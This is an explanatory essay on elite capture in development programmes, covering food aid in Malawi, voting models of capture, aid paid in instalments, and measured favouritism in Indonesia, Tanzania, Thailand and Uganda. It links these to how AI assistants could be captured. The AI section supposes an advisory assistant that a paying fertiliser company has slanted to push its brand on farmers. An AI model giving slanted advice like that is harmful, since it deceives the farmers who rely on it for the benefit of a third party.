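# Elite capture of capable AI assistants and what decentralization research predicts

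## What is elite capture, and what would it mean for AI assistants?

Elite capture happens when already powerful members of a group use position, ties or payment to get benefits meant for the whole group. Development economists have studied it for decades, mostly in the public programmes of lower-income countries, where a national government supplies food, credit or paid work and someone local decides which households receive it. Something similar could happen with AI assistants, which are general AI systems that answer questions, give advice and carry out tasks for users. Companies, ministries and employers often control access to these systems, and any of them can favour some users over others.

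Food aid in Malawi illustrates how capture can arise. In 2012 the country devalued its currency, prices rose by 20 to 30 percent, and a drought spoiled the harvest. The government responded with food parcels. The average recipient household got 103 kilograms of maize along with beans, peas, soy and oil, worth about $72 in total, in an area where households were spending less than $10 per person a month. Officials said the food was for the poor, but they set no income threshold or formula and left village chiefs to name the households.

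Basurto, Dupas and Robinson (2020), in *Decentralization and efficiency of subsidy targeting*, followed 1,559 households in 61 villages through this period. Of the villagers they asked, 73 percent said the chief alone decided who got the food. Nine in ten chiefs had inherited the position, the government did not check their choices afterwards, and only one chief reported ever having been suspended. Relatives of the chief were 12 percentage points more likely to get food than otherwise similar households in the same village. But the relatives were about as poor as everybody else, and if anything slightly less educated, so the favouritism sent little food to people who didn't need it. The chiefs also used their local knowledge and were more likely to give food to households that had just been through a drought or flood.

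The national government is the centre here, and the chief is the intermediary, the person or body between the source of a benefit and its intended recipients, in this case poor households. The chief also belongs to the local elite. Dilip Mookherjee, in *Decentralised targeting of transfer programmes*, divides such elites into a traditional part (landlords, influential families, tribal and religious leaders, rich businesspeople) and a political part, the local officials who are appointed or elected and periodically replaced. A Malawian chief is a traditional leader who does an official's job. His power over the food came from discretion, the freedom to choose who receives a benefit instead of following a published rule.

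Economists call the choice of recipients targeting, and it can go wrong in two ways. An inclusion error is giving the benefit to a household that doesn't qualify, and an exclusion error is denying it to one that does. When the number of parcels is fixed, each inclusion error causes an exclusion error, because a qualifying household goes without. Judged by food spending, about 15 percent of households in the Malawian villages qualified for food aid but did not receive it, and about the same share received it without qualifying. These errors are poor evidence of capture, because a chief can misjudge who is hungry, particularly where fortunes change as fast as they do in these villages. Capture can also occur without raising the error rate, because a chief who gives a parcel to a poor cousin instead of an equally poor stranger has made no targeting error.

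### Capture, corruption and clientelism

In the narrow sense, elite capture is an exchange in which local officials give government benefits or other privileges to landlords and business owners in return for campaign money or bribes. Mookherjee defines corruption as officials keeping benefits for themselves or favouring households that bribe them or know them personally. By these definitions, a chief who favours his nephew is engaging in corruption but not elite capture. Mookherjee acknowledges that the line is blurry, especially where traditional leaders also hold office, and uses "elite capture" for both. This broad sense is more practical because position, personal ties and payment can each direct the same benefit to the same household.

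An elite can capture a benefit by keeping it from others, even if it has no use for the benefit itself. Researchers whose work Mookherjee reviews found that large landowners in the Indian state of Maharashtra had discouraged poor villagers from taking jobs under a government employment guarantee. The landowners wanted their labourers to have no alternative, which kept wages low and preserved old habits of dependence.

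Clientelism, the giving of benefits in exchange for political support, hurts different people than elite capture does. For example, of two equally poor widows, one might get a housing grant because she goes to the ruling party's rallies, while the other gets nothing because she supports the opposition. Mookherjee calls this horizontal inequity, which is unfairness between people with the same need. Capture produces vertical inequity, in which the elite gains at the expense of everyone below it. *Political Clientelism and Capture* (Bardhan and Mookherjee, 2023) presents a formal model of a village where both occur. More capture raises the elite's share of the benefit, while more clientelism lowers it because the votes of the poor are cheaper to buy.

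This makes a programme hard to judge from outside. If most of the money reaches poor households, the programme will look well targeted, even if officials are withholding it from every poor household that backs the other party. When the budget is too small to help everyone who deserves it, as is often the case in poor countries, officials have to turn away some deserving people anyway, so an auditor will struggle to show that officials chose them for political reasons. Clientelism also gives officials a reason to prefer handouts to roads or irrigation, since they cannot stop one disloyal family from using a road.

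Elite capture differs from ordinary inequality because it requires a benefit with intended recipients and someone powerful who diverts it from them. A landlord who ends up with the vouchers that the government printed for poor farmers has diverted a benefit meant for them. If he buys ten bags of fertiliser at the market price, he has more than his neighbours, but he has diverted nothing.

Controlling a decision is also different from profiting from it. The World Bank's *CDD and Elite Capture* (2008), a note on community-driven development (programmes that give communities money and let them choose and run their own projects), observes that elites dominate local decisions nearly everywhere, including in established democracies. It adds that where institutions are transparent and answerable to citizens, elites often do what their constituents want. Malawi fits this fairly well. About 95 percent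 of villagers said that there had been a public meeting about who should get subsidies, but most still said that the chief had decided. The chiefs' control was close to complete, yet their families' profit from it was real but modest, far less than that control alone would suggest.

### Why governments decentralized, and who had warned against it

Decentralization means moving decisions about public money or services from a central government to local governments or communities. Between 1950 and 1990, most developing countries did the reverse, with central bureaucracies handing out land, credit, seed, food and jobs. People grew disenchanted because officials often failed to reach the poor and took bribes, and leakage (money or goods that never reached any intended recipient) was common.

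From the 1990s, many governments gave the task to elected local officials instead. According to Mookherjee, they hoped that local officials would know who was poor and would have to face the voters if they ignored the poor. India went furthest. *Two Hundred and Fifty-Thousand Democracies* (George, Rao and Sharan, 2024) describes how a 1992 constitutional amendment created some 250,000 elected village councils, with regular elections, public assemblies, and seats reserved for women and disadvantaged castes. Community-driven development spread at the same time, and the World Bank has sponsored such programmes in nearly 90 countries.

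The worry that local elites would use local power for themselves is much older than this wave. Economists often trace it to James Madison's *The Federalist 10*, a November 1787 essay supporting the proposed US constitution. Madison wrote about faction, which he defined as any group of citizens, large or small, whose shared passion or interest sets them against the rights of others or the good of the whole. He argued that a small society has few distinct interests, so one of them will often command a majority, and its members, living close together, can more easily "execute their plans of oppression". A large republic has so many interests that no single one is likely to dominate.

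Madison, however, feared majorities more than a rich few. He thought a minority faction might obstruct the government, but that voters would stop it from ruling. His examples of factional schemes were abolishing debts and dividing property equally, which a poor majority might impose on a wealthy minority. Modern research on elite capture, by contrast, studies minorities that get their way even though everybody votes. Madison came closest to this problem when he discussed candidates who win office by intrigue or corruption and then betray the people who elected them, which he expected to be harder in large electorates. His argument about size still applies to elites, since a handful of landowners in one village can coordinate at least as easily as a majority can.

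In India the fear was about caste. B. R. Ambedkar, the lawyer who led the drafting of the constitution, came from a community that higher castes treated as untouchable. In 1948 he told the Constituent Assembly that the village was "a sink of localism, a den of ignorance". Mohandas Gandhi had wanted self-governing villages to be the foundation of a free India, and many delegates agreed with him. In the *Constituent Assembly Debates*, one of them, Arun Chandra Guha, replied that the Congress movement had taught its members to see village councils as the base of the whole administration. Ambedkar largely won. The constitution mentioned village councils only among its "directive principles", and George and colleagues explain that this left regional governments free to decide whether to set them up. That changed with the amendment of 1992.

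The case for local control and the case against it both rest on the intermediary's closeness to the recipients. An intermediary who lives among them knows who needs help, but is also a relative, landlord or creditor of some of them, which can bias who gets it.

### What could be captured in the case of AI

An AI assistant also reaches people through intermediaries. A company develops it, and then an employer, a ministry, a school or a software platform often decides who may use it and on what terms. Elites could capture at least three things along the way: access to the assistant, its conduct, and the gains from using it.

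Capture of access to assistants most closely resembles capture of food aid. Suppose a health ministry buys a thousand licences for a capable medical assistant, intending them for rural clinics, but most end up in the capital's teaching hospitals, where the minister's friends work. Counting licences would detect that case but miss others. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether people can get AI agents, assistants that carry out many steps on their own, from how good those agents are and how many each person can run. One person may have a single weak agent while another directs hundreds of strong ones. The paper also raises the possibility that governments will keep the best agents at home and let companies export versions that plan less well.

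Conduct is a matter of whose interests the assistant serves when interests conflict. Imagine that an agriculture ministry gives every small farmer a free advisory assistant, and that a fertiliser company pays the contractor to make it recommend the company's brand. Every farmer has access, but the benefit goes to the company. A sack of maize can't be slanted in quite this way, because it feeds whoever eats it. In this respect an assistant is more like the village chief than the food, because it stands between people and what they need and exercises some judgement about what they get. For Sharp and colleagues, how to design public agents that serve public rather than commercial interests is an open question. They also expect people with few other resources to depend on agents most, and so to suffer most when an agent works badly or the service stops. If they are right, a slanted assistant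 would most harm the people least able to get a second opinion.

Elites can capture the gains from an assistant even when access is equal and the assistant is honest. If good advice raises every tenant farmer's harvest and the landlord then raises every rent by the same amount, the landlord takes the whole gain. Sharp and colleagues describe a larger version of this, in which systems that can run whole business processes shift national income from workers to the owners of capital. They make this claim cautiously, since the evidence on jobs is mixed. Several studies of earlier AI tools found that the least experienced workers gained the most, but nobody knows whether that will last once agents do the work with little human help.

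Of the three, gains are the hardest to tell apart from ordinary inequality, though access raises the same difficulty. The Malawian government had said who the food was for, but when a company sells a better model at a higher price, no particular group was supposed to receive it instead of the customers. The idea of capture applies most clearly where public money pays for the assistant, or where a government or developer has committed to sharing the benefits widely. In other cases, whether it applies depends on what one thinks people are owed. Sharp and colleagues leave open what a fair distribution of agents would be, but they discuss a proposal called universal basic agency, under which every citizen would be entitled to an agent of decent quality as a matter of justice. Anyone who accepts that proposal will count as capture much of what others consider ordinary market outcomes.

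The link between research on elite capture and research on AI is an inference that few works draw directly. Even *Agentic Inequality*, which covers much of the same ground, builds on studies of the digital divide and of regulatory capture (industries influencing their regulators to serve the industries' own interests) and does not cite the studies of village chiefs and local councils. Those studies measured who got fertiliser, food, loans and jobs. They can suggest which arrangements for distributing AI deserve suspicion, but they can't be used to estimate how large the diversion would be.

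## When does theory expect elites to capture a programme?

Madison's belief that small communities are easier to dominate than large ones became the common presumption about local government, but economists rarely examined when it would hold. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2000), in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, examined this by modelling an election in which the rich help pay for the campaigns. In the model, the rich gain most when few voters understand the parties' policies, when the rich organise well, and when one party is nearly certain to win. These conditions can arise in a village council or a national parliament, so neither is generally safer from capture.

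### How campaign money changes policy

The model has two parties that care only about winning. Before the election, each announces a policy, such as a way of dividing a welfare budget, which it carries out if it wins. Voters are poor, middle-income or rich, and each class contains informed and uninformed people. Party loyalty affects how all of them vote, but informed voters also compare what the two policies would do for them, while uninformed voters lean towards whichever party spends more on its campaign. Bardhan and Mookherjee assume that the poor are the least informed class, because political awareness tends to rise with education and income.

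Only the rich have a lobby. Some of them fund it, and the other rich people benefit without contributing. The lobby offers each party campaign money in return for a policy that the rich prefer. A party that moves towards the rich loses some informed votes but uses the money to win uninformed ones, so it will move as long as it doesn't lose votes overall.

Each party ends up choosing its policy as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the three classes' welfare. The weights are:

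- for the poor and for the middle class, share of voters × awareness
- for the rich, share of voters × (awareness + lobby cohesion × effectiveness of campaign money × the party's chance of winning)

Awareness is the fraction of a class that is informed, and cohesion is the fraction of the rich who pay into the lobby. The effectiveness of campaign money is the uninformed share of all voters multiplied by a scale parameter for how strongly they respond to spending. If everybody were informed, money would win no votes and each person would count equally. The chance of winning also matters, because the lobby gains little from a promise by a likely loser.

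Suppose half of the voters are poor, 40 percent are middle-income and 10 percent are rich. Awareness is 0.3 among the poor, 0.5 in the middle and 0.8 among the rich. Half of the rich contribute to the lobby, the party has a 0.6 chance of winning, and the scale parameter is 1. Informed voters then make up 43 percent of the electorate (0.15 + 0.20 + 0.08), which leaves 57 percent whom campaign money can sway. The lobby adds 0.5 × 0.57 × 0.6, or about 0.17, to the weight of each rich voter. The table compares this case with three variations, using the weight per person (the class's weight divided by its share of voters).

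| Case | Weight of a poor voter | Weight of a rich voter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.30 | 0.97 | 3.2 |
| No lobby | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| Awareness of the poor rises to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.9 |
| Lobby cohesion rises to 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.11 | 3.7 |

Suppose the party has $100 per person to hand out and each extra dollar is worth less to someone who has already received a lot (formally, welfare is the logarithm of the amount received). With such a ratio, the party would give about $67 to each poor person, $112 to each middle-income person and $217 to each rich one.

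Most of this bias would exist without the lobby. Mookherjee (2012), in *Accountability of Local and State Governments in India*, explains that parties court people who might switch sides because of a policy, which people are unlikely to do if they don't know what the policies would do. He adds that turnout has a similar effect, so the poor can recover some influence by voting in larger numbers than the rich. In the example, informing the poor helps them both by increasing the weight parties give them and by shrinking the share of the electorate that money can sway from 57 to 47 percent.

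Awareness matters more than money here partly because of the scale parameter, which is a guess. If uninformed voters responded about three times more strongly to campaign spending than assumed, the lobby would add as much to a rich voter's weight as the awareness gap does. The result also depends on the model's assumption that only the rich organise. A union of farm labourers that funded campaigns would presumably give its members similar extra weight.

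Bardhan and Mookherjee expect capture to increase with poverty and illiteracy, since both leave more voters uninformed. They expect it to increase with inequality too, but only if awareness rises quickly between the poor and the middle class and then levels off. In that case, a society split between rich and poor has fewer informed voters than an equally wealthy society with a large middle class. The example doesn't meet this condition, because awareness rises more from the middle class to the rich (0.3) than from the poor to the middle class (0.2).

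### Is local government easier to capture than national government?

Bardhan and Mookherjee start from a case in which local and national elections produce the same policies. They assume that every district has the same mix of classes, that opinion swings the same way in all districts at once, and that national elections are winner-takes-all. They also assume that voters know as much about local politics as national, and that the rich organise equally well at both levels. Any difference in capture between the two levels must then come from the failure of at least one of these assumptions.

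Some differences between local and national politics support Madison's view that local governments are easier to capture. The media usually pay more attention to national politics, which may leave voters less informed about their local council. The rich of a whole country are also more numerous and varied than the rich of one district, so they find it harder to act together.

Differences in how close local and national elections are can make local governments either less or more captured than the national one. Suppose that one party has a small lead everywhere, but each district also has its own unpredictable swings. Those swings largely cancel out across the country, so the leading party is more likely to win nationally than in any single district. The lobby has more reason to invest in a likely winner, so for most plausible patterns of swings, local governments are less captured. But suppose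 that half of the districts are strongholds of one party and half of the other. Local elections are then predictable while the national one is close, so local governments are more captured. In the example above, raising a party's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.95 raises the ratio from 3.1 to 3.6.

A party fighting a national election can also spend its campaign funds wherever they win the most votes. In the model, these are the most unequal districts, which have the most uninformed voters. Money is therefore more valuable in national politics, and each dollar gives the lobby more influence. If the last dollar spent in a district won as many votes as the first, the party would spend everything in the most unequal districts, and the national government would be as captured as the worst local one. More realistically, returns diminish and the party spreads its money out, so national capture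 falls between the local extremes. Decentralization would then increase capture in unequal districts, where the poor most need protection, and reduce it in equal ones.

Power-sharing tends to reduce capture at the national level. When two parties govern in coalition, policy is a compromise between their platforms, whereas a dominant party in a district can do as it likes. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2002), in *Relative Capture of Local and Central Governments*, apply this to proportional representation as well. They conclude that researchers can't determine from theory which level is more captured and have to measure it case by case.

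All of this assumes that the central government is also run by politicians who need votes. *Community-Based Development in the Context of Within Group Heterogeneity* (Platteau, 2003) summarises another of their models, in which unelected central officials supply services such as water and electricity and take as much in bribes as they can. Local governments face voters but give extra weight to the elite. Handing services to local governments expands supply, but the elite gets too much of it. The problem is worse if local governments can also set taxes, because they can make the poor pay for services that the rich use. User fees avoid this because people who don't want a service needn't pay for it. With fees, decentralization beats central control however captured the local government is. But fees help little with food, health care or schooling, because the poor often can't afford them.

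### When parties can punish disloyal voters

In the 2000 model, parties cannot punish people for voting against them. Bardhan and Mookherjee dropped this restriction in their 2023 model, which they built to explain some puzzling effects of reserving seats on village councils in West Bengal. In that model, a winning party can try to withhold a benefit from a household that voted for its opponent, and it is more likely to succeed with groups it can monitor well. Households therefore consider who is likely to win, because a party that will probably lose is unlikely to be able to carry out its threat.

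A party now weights an ordinary household by the household's readiness to switch parties × (s + (1 − s) × the party's chance of winning × the probability of punishment). Here s is the importance of sincere voting, meaning people support the better policy regardless of threats. The elite's weight has the same form, plus a capture term equal to the effectiveness of campaign money × the party's chance of winning.

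Suppose readiness to switch is 1 for everyone, s is 0.5, the chance of winning is 0.6 and the effectiveness of money is 1. Without punishment, an ordinary household has a weight of 0.5 and an elite household 1.1, a ratio of 2.2. If the party can punish any disloyal household with probability 0.5, everyone's weight rises by 0.15 and the ratio falls to 1.9. The elite's bonus from the lobby stays the same but is now a smaller part of the total, so clientelism lowers the elite's share.

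Equally poor households fare differently when parties can monitor some groups better than others. If the probability of punishment is 0.8 for one poor group and 0.2 for another, their weights would be 0.74 and 0.56 respectively. The lobby's bonus and the advantage of closely monitored groups both grow with a party's chance of winning, so both distortions are likely to be larger under a dominant party.

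The model covers only benefits that a party can give to one household and deny to another. It also assumes that a higher level of government fixes the budget, and that the lobby's money changes policies without changing anyone's odds of winning. Bardhan and Mookherjee do not model how parties get around the secret ballot, though they note that attendance at rallies can reveal whom people support. If parties couldn't learn whom people support, the probability of punishment would be zero and only capture would remain.

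### Paying a local leader in instalments

Election models are of little use where leaders don't depend on votes, as with the Malawian chiefs who inherited their positions. Platteau also criticises these models for ignoring other ways communities hold leaders to account. His own work concerns foreign aid agencies that give money to villages through a local leader. It draws on an experience that *The Risk of Resource Misappropriation in Community-Driven Development* (Platteau and Gaspart, 2003) describes in detail.

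In the late 1990s, a Western European aid organisation began working with a village association in the Sahel, founded by a young schoolteacher who was the son of a local chief. The organisation spent two years improving the association's rules and planning before it paid for any projects. The leader still falsified accounts and inflated invoices, and contractors used poor materials. Two active members and the accountant helped expose him. The general assembly then re-elected him, and the accountant lost his job. Members said that "everybody around him benefited from the project" and that a leader could expect to benefit more. The leader admitted taking the money and considered it his due, although the organisation already paid him a comfortable salary.

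Platteau and Gaspart explain the members' attitude with a bargaining game. The agency will pay only if the villagers form a group and accept a leader. The leader proposes how to share the money, and if the villagers refuse, nobody gets anything. Villagers who have no alternative are better off accepting even a small share, so the leader can keep nearly everything. An agency that understood this and cared about the poor would not pay.

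Paying in instalments gives the agency some leverage, because it can cancel the second payment if it detects fraud in the first. But if everyone is purely calculating, the plan fails. The leader will steal the last instalment, since nothing comes after it. The agency foresees this and won't pay it, so the leader has no reason to be honest with the instalment before. The same reasoning eliminates every earlier payment. Adding more instalments doesn't help as long as everyone knows which one is the last. An open-ended programme would avoid the problem, but donors usually want communities to become self-supporting.

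Platteau and Gaspart's solution relies on a norm of fairness under which villagers refuse to let their share shrink over time. The leader has to offer a decent share of the first instalment to keep the risk of detection low, and the villagers then insist on the same share of the second. They must be strong enough to make him keep his promise, but if they were also strong enough to negotiate the share, the agency might not need instalments. The agency must also be willing to cancel the second payment, even though finding another village costs money.

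They also simulated the mechanism with invented values. With the weakest detection, and an agency that values help in the second period half as much as immediate help, 37 percent of the money reaches the poor, and the agency holds back 84 percent for the second instalment. Making detection three times as effective raises the poor's share to 55 percent and lets the agency hold back only 54 percent. The agency's patience has a smaller effect. With this better detection, the poor get 50 percent from a very impatient agency and 61 percent from a fairly patient one. These runs also change how much of a cancelled payment the agency can use elsewhere, so patience alone may matter less than this. Even in the most favourable run, the leader keeps a quarter of the money.

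*Is Cheap Aid Money for Participatory Development Desirable for the Poor?* (Platteau and Gaspart, 2007) replaces the fairness norm, which is a strong assumption, with the agency's commitment and the villagers' bargaining power. The agency commits to paying the last instalment whenever it has found no fraud, even if it expects the leader to keep much of it, so the payment is in effect a bonus for earlier good behaviour. The villagers can still secure part of it because they are now organised and the leader has to live with them after the project ends. In this version, cheaper aid money reduces the share that reaches the poor in each village and may not leave them better off in absolute terms. More aid can still help by reaching villages that previously had none.

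Cancelling a payment punishes the villagers along with the leader, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about fraud. An agency could offer to keep paying if the villagers denounced and replaced him, but Platteau and Gaspart doubt this would work. The villagers may fear that the next leader will be worse, and the current leader's rivals may accuse him falsely.

### Competition between donors and between leaders

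The instalment mechanism works best when a village has only one possible donor. Platteau (2004), in *Monitoring Elite Capture in Community-Driven Development*, argues that rival donors weaken it because a leader caught stealing from one can turn to another. Competition also makes agencies hurry to spend money before a rival arrives, and makes it harder for them to find another village for cancelled funds. If money is plentiful and competition is intense, agencies drop their safeguards and the villagers get "crumbs".

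Donors could share a blacklist of dishonest leaders, but each has reasons not to contribute to it. Reporting a theft takes effort and mostly helps other agencies. It can also cost the reporting agency its funding, because taxpayers and private givers tend to see a detected fraud as a failure, even though it may be a sign of good monitoring. Platteau concludes that donors cannot control elite capture as long as their funders punish reported failures and reward reported successes. A blacklist also does not deter a leader who is content to steal once and retire.

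In theory, competition among leaders reduces capture. Platteau and Gaspart expect that if many leaders in a village competed freely to bring in aid, villagers could demand all of it. In practice, leaders often head factions based on kinship, and their followers do not easily change sides. A few leaders can also agree to divide the money among themselves, and donors encourage this when they insist on dealing with a single village association. If the leaders do compete, their feuds may damage the village's ability to act together.

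### When leaders control what the donor hears

A leader can also capture a project without stealing anything, by misrepresenting what the village needs. Platteau and Gaspart report that for many projects supported by the World Bank's Social Funds, a headman or schoolteacher made the choice before any public meeting and informed the community afterwards. Leaders learn the vocabulary donors like, and some organise rallies or build community centres to give an impression of participation. Looking for missing money wouldn't reveal this kind of capture, since the leader may spend every dollar on the project the donor approved.

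A donor that learns more about a village can leave the poor worse off. *Information Distortion in Participatory Development Programs* (Platteau, Somville and Wahhaj, 2010) models an elite that proposes a project knowing that the donor has only an imperfect idea of what the poor want. Under some conditions, the poor do better when the donor is less certain about what they want, or more tolerant of capture.

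The result about knowledge has a plausible intuition behind it. Suppose the poor want a well, the elite wants an irrigation canal, and the donor will accept some compromise between them. If the elite can predict exactly what the donor believes, it can ask for the most canal-like project the donor will still approve. If it can't, asking for that much risks losing the grant, so a more modest proposal is safer. This argument is not a proof, and it assumes the elite would prefer a compromise to nothing.

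The later *Elite Capture Through Information Distortion* (2014) uses the same kind of model. When the donor's errors follow a normal distribution, better information about what the poor need is likely to increase capture, while a better alternative use for the donor's money generally reduces it. With other distributions, even a better alternative can encourage the elite to propose what it wants for itself. These results all assume that the elite alone decides what to propose, so they don't cover a donor who can hear directly from the poor without the elite choosing the options.

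## How much do elites take in practice?

Economists have tried to measure how much elites take, since theory alone can't settle it. Most compare equally poor households to see whether those with ties to local leaders receive more. In Indonesian villages, officials' families had an advantage, but it did very little harm. In part of Tanzania, officials' families got most of the fertiliser and seed vouchers, and in the Indian state of Maharashtra, landlords held back an entire programme.

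### Capture can be common and still cost little

Indonesia seemed a likely place to find serious elite capture because it had a reputation for corruption and local leaders helped decide who received much of the government's aid to the poor. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues surveyed almost 4,000 households in 400 villages for *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (2013). They identified elite households by asking villagers to name local leaders and the leaders' relatives. They also distinguished formal leaders, who hold official posts such as village head, from informal ones such as teachers and religious leaders.

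Formal leaders and their relatives were 8 percentage points more likely than equally well-off households to have free health insurance, 5 points more likely to have received a temporary cash grant, and 3 points more likely to get subsidised rice. Informal leaders' families were 6 to 7 points less likely to get each of these. The advantage evidently came from holding office rather than from being respected.

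Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, a shorter paper with the same title, calculated how much this changes who benefits. They used health insurance, where the advantage was largest. Formal leaders' families made up about 15 percent of the population and were 9 percent richer than others, and 42 percent of all households had the insurance. Capture therefore makes the average recipient richer by about

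0.15 × (0.08 / 0.42) × 0.09 = 0.003, or 0.3 percent.

In a village of 1,000 households, about 12 of the 420 insured households would be insured because of a tie to an official. Those 12 would be only slightly better off than the households they displaced.

The same researchers then estimated the effect on welfare, counting an extra dollar as worth more to a poor household than a richer one. In the table, 100 percent is the gain a programme would produce if it reached exactly the poorest households. The last column shows the gain possible with an accurate proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from easily checked facts such as housing and assets.

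| Programme | As run | Without formal leaders' advantage | With an accurate proxy means test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 61.8% | 62.9% | 78.4% |
| Temporary cash grant | 60.2% | 61.0% | 77.3% |
| Subsidised rice | 88.3% | 88.7% | 94.9% |
| Conditional cash transfer | 26.4% | 26.2% | 41.4% |

Ending capture would add about half a percentage point on average, and accurate testing would add more than 20 times as much. For the conditional cash transfer, most of the gain from accurate testing would come from better data on households' assets, and little from considering families that village leaders had left off the candidate list.

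Researchers also ran an experiment on the conditional cash transfer, which paid poor families about $150 a year for up to six years. In half of the villages, surveyors applied the formula as usual. In the other half, residents ranked households by poverty at a local meeting, and for half of these meetings the hamlet head invited only five to eight leaders. Leaders' families were no more likely to get the money under any of these arrangements, even when leaders met alone.

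Alatas and colleagues also found no capture in the list of poor households the government compiled in 2008. Elites gained an advantage only later, when local officials handed out benefits and could still adjust who got them, so an auditor who checked only the official list would have missed it.

The advantage was greatest in villages that had received many benefits relative to their poverty. It also appeared in programmes meant for roughly the poorest 40 percent of households, but not in the conditional transfer, which was for the poorest 5 percent. This may be because a hamlet head can more plausibly claim that his brother is among the poorest 40 percent than among the poorest 5 percent. Indonesian officials may also have served the poorest first and then favoured their own families with what was left.

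Alatas and colleagues conclude that governments can go too far in preventing capture. Programmes that bypass local leaders lose those leaders' knowledge of who is poor, and ordinary citizens may be worse at running projects. Leaders also have less reason to acquire skills they won't be allowed to use. The researchers would rather train leaders than exclude them, even if some occasionally pocket part of the money.

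This argument is persuasive for the programmes studied, but it depends on a narrow measure of harm. The calculation covers only who receives benefits, so it leaves out money or rice that officials steal outright. It also counts almost no loss when officials favour relatives who are as poor as everyone else. It assumes the government's existing oversight stays in place, so it doesn't show how much officials would take without it.

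The result also depends on elites being few, only slightly favoured and only slightly richer than others. If their advantage were 24 points instead of 8 and they were twice as rich as everyone else, the same formula would give almost 9 percent instead of 0.3. Alatas and colleagues expect that elites elsewhere are also few and not much richer than their neighbours.

### Vouchers, loans and seeds for the well connected

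In *Who is Vouching for the Input Voucher?*, Pan and Christiaensen (2012) studied vouchers that paid half the price of fertiliser and improved seed in Tanzania's Kilimanjaro region in 2009. In each village, an elected committee of three men and three women chose the recipients, and the village assembly approved the list. Households with an elected official made up about 42 percent of those surveyed but received 60 percent of the vouchers. In Indonesia, by comparison, formal leaders' families would have held about 17 percent of the health insurance places while making up 15 percent of the population.

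The Tanzanian elite was large partly because it included people in minor posts, such as leaders of cells of about ten households. Those closer to the decision had a greater advantage. Committees selected 26 percent of all households, 35 percent of those with an elected official, and 47 percent of those with a committee member. After Pan and Christiaensen accounted for differences such as education, poverty and past use of fertiliser, a seat on the committee still raised a household's chance of selection by 27 percentage points, and elected office raised it by 11. Some of the committee members' advantage may have compensated them for unpaid work.

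The vouchers went to the wrong people by most standards. The government wanted to prioritise households headed by women and farmers who had used little fertiliser or improved seed, and to exclude anyone growing maize or rice on more than a hectare. Committees instead favoured larger growers and farmers who already used fertiliser. Pan and Christiaensen measured targeting as the share of intended recipients who got a voucher minus the share of other households who did. A perfect programme would score 1 and a lottery about 0. The vouchers did worse than a lottery, scoring −0.09 for reaching the poor and −0.19 for reaching farmers who had not used fertiliser before.

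Capture doesn't explain all of this. Farmers had to pay the other half of the price, which probably deterred some poor households. But among villages with the same number of vouchers, those where officials and committee members took more did worse at reaching the poor. Officials' and committee members' households got about four of every ten additional vouchers, less than their average share, so others got a larger share when a village received more vouchers. Pan and Christiaensen suspect that officials served their own group first and became more selective afterwards. If so, this is the reverse of Indonesia, where capture was more likely once there was something to spare.

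Subsidised credit gives a committee more excuses for favouritism than food or cash does, because it can justify a loan by saying the borrower is poor, productive or likely to repay, and outsiders can't easily check any of these. Thailand's Million Baht programme, which began in 2001, gave each village one million baht, about $22,500, for loans managed by an elected committee. In *Essays on Development Economics*, Vera Cossio (2018) used surveys from before the programme to study who later borrowed. Households with family or economic ties to the village council were 20 percentage points more likely to get a loan, and still 10 points more likely after he accounted for their credit history, type of business and number of connections in the village.

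The remaining gap could reflect the committee's better knowledge of people it dealt with often. To test this, Vera Cossio compared loans the same household had taken from the programme and from privately funded credit groups. Connected households paid 1.5 percentage points less interest to the programme than to the private groups, and the programme earned about 2 points less on its loans to them. Unconnected households got similar terms from both. Because the test compares each household with itself, reliability as a borrower can't easily explain the difference, and favouritism is the more likely cause.

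Some of the money reached unconnected households anyway. Connected families lent more to other households, and unconnected families borrowed more from relatives and other informal lenders. This made up for about a third of the gap in programme borrowing. But the informal loans cost about 14 percent a year, twice the programme's rate, according to *From Empowerment to Inequality* (2024), an Inter-American Development Bank summary of this research. Vera-Cossio (2022), in *Targeting Credit through Community Members*, estimates that removing the advantage of connections would cut inequality within villages by 9.7 percent but raise village output by only 0.9 to 1.5 percent.

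An experiment in Uganda separated the effect of a tie to the local agent from other differences between households. The charity BRAC hired one successful, locally well-known farmer per village as its agent to give the poorest farmers improved seeds and training. Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues (2022), in *Social Incentives, Delivery Agents, and the Effectiveness of Development Interventions*, had BRAC shortlist two candidates in each village, recorded which farmers knew each of them, and picked the agent at random. Farmers who knew only the chosen candidate should therefore resemble those who knew only the other.

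Agents served 1.9 percent of the farmers who knew only the losing candidate and about 8 percent of those who knew only the agent. This gap of 6.2 percentage points is smaller than the advantage Indonesian officials' families had with health insurance, but it is larger in relative terms. Farmers who knew only the agent were about four times as likely to be served, while the Indonesian advantage raised a 42 percent chance of getting insurance by about a fifth.

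Knowing the agent raised the chance of being served from 1.4 percent to about 9 percent for farmers who were not poor, but poor farmers gained nothing from it. Bandiera and colleagues think the farmers who benefited gave the agents something in return. The researchers did not observe any payments, but agents accumulated more assets than similar candidates in villages without the programme, and only if they had ties to farmers who were not poor. They estimate that the agents' extra gain was seven times what the average farmer got from the programme.

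Overall, the programme still raised farmers' profits by an average of $13, or 44 percent, in the last season. Agents with more acquaintances also served more people. BRAC faced a trade-off because the ties that made agents work harder also drew them towards better-off farmers.

### When elites control land and work

The most harmful elites may not need to take any particular benefit. In 1896 British officials made paramount chiefs the only local authority across rural Sierra Leone, and recognised only certain families in each chiefdom as eligible to supply a chief. These families still have that privilege. Local notables elect each chief for life, and chiefs control access to land.

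In *Chiefs*, Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson (2013) expected chiefs to govern better where they had more rivals, because a family that governs badly is then more likely to lose the next election. They interviewed elders in all 149 chiefdoms to count the ruling families. Moving from the bottom quarter of chiefdoms (1.8 families) to the top quarter (7.7) was associated with about 7 percentage points more literacy, on a base of 37 percent. School attainment was higher by about as much, and children were healthier. Employment outside farming was 2.3 points higher, on a base of 11 percent.

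Acemoglu and colleagues found no relationship between the number of ruling families in a chiefdom and how heavily the colonial government had taxed it in the 1890s, a rough guide to its wealth at the time. This suggests that chiefdoms with more ruling families didn't have them because they were more prosperous. The number often depended on accidents, such as whether a chief had a male heir or how many leaders had come with an invading war party.

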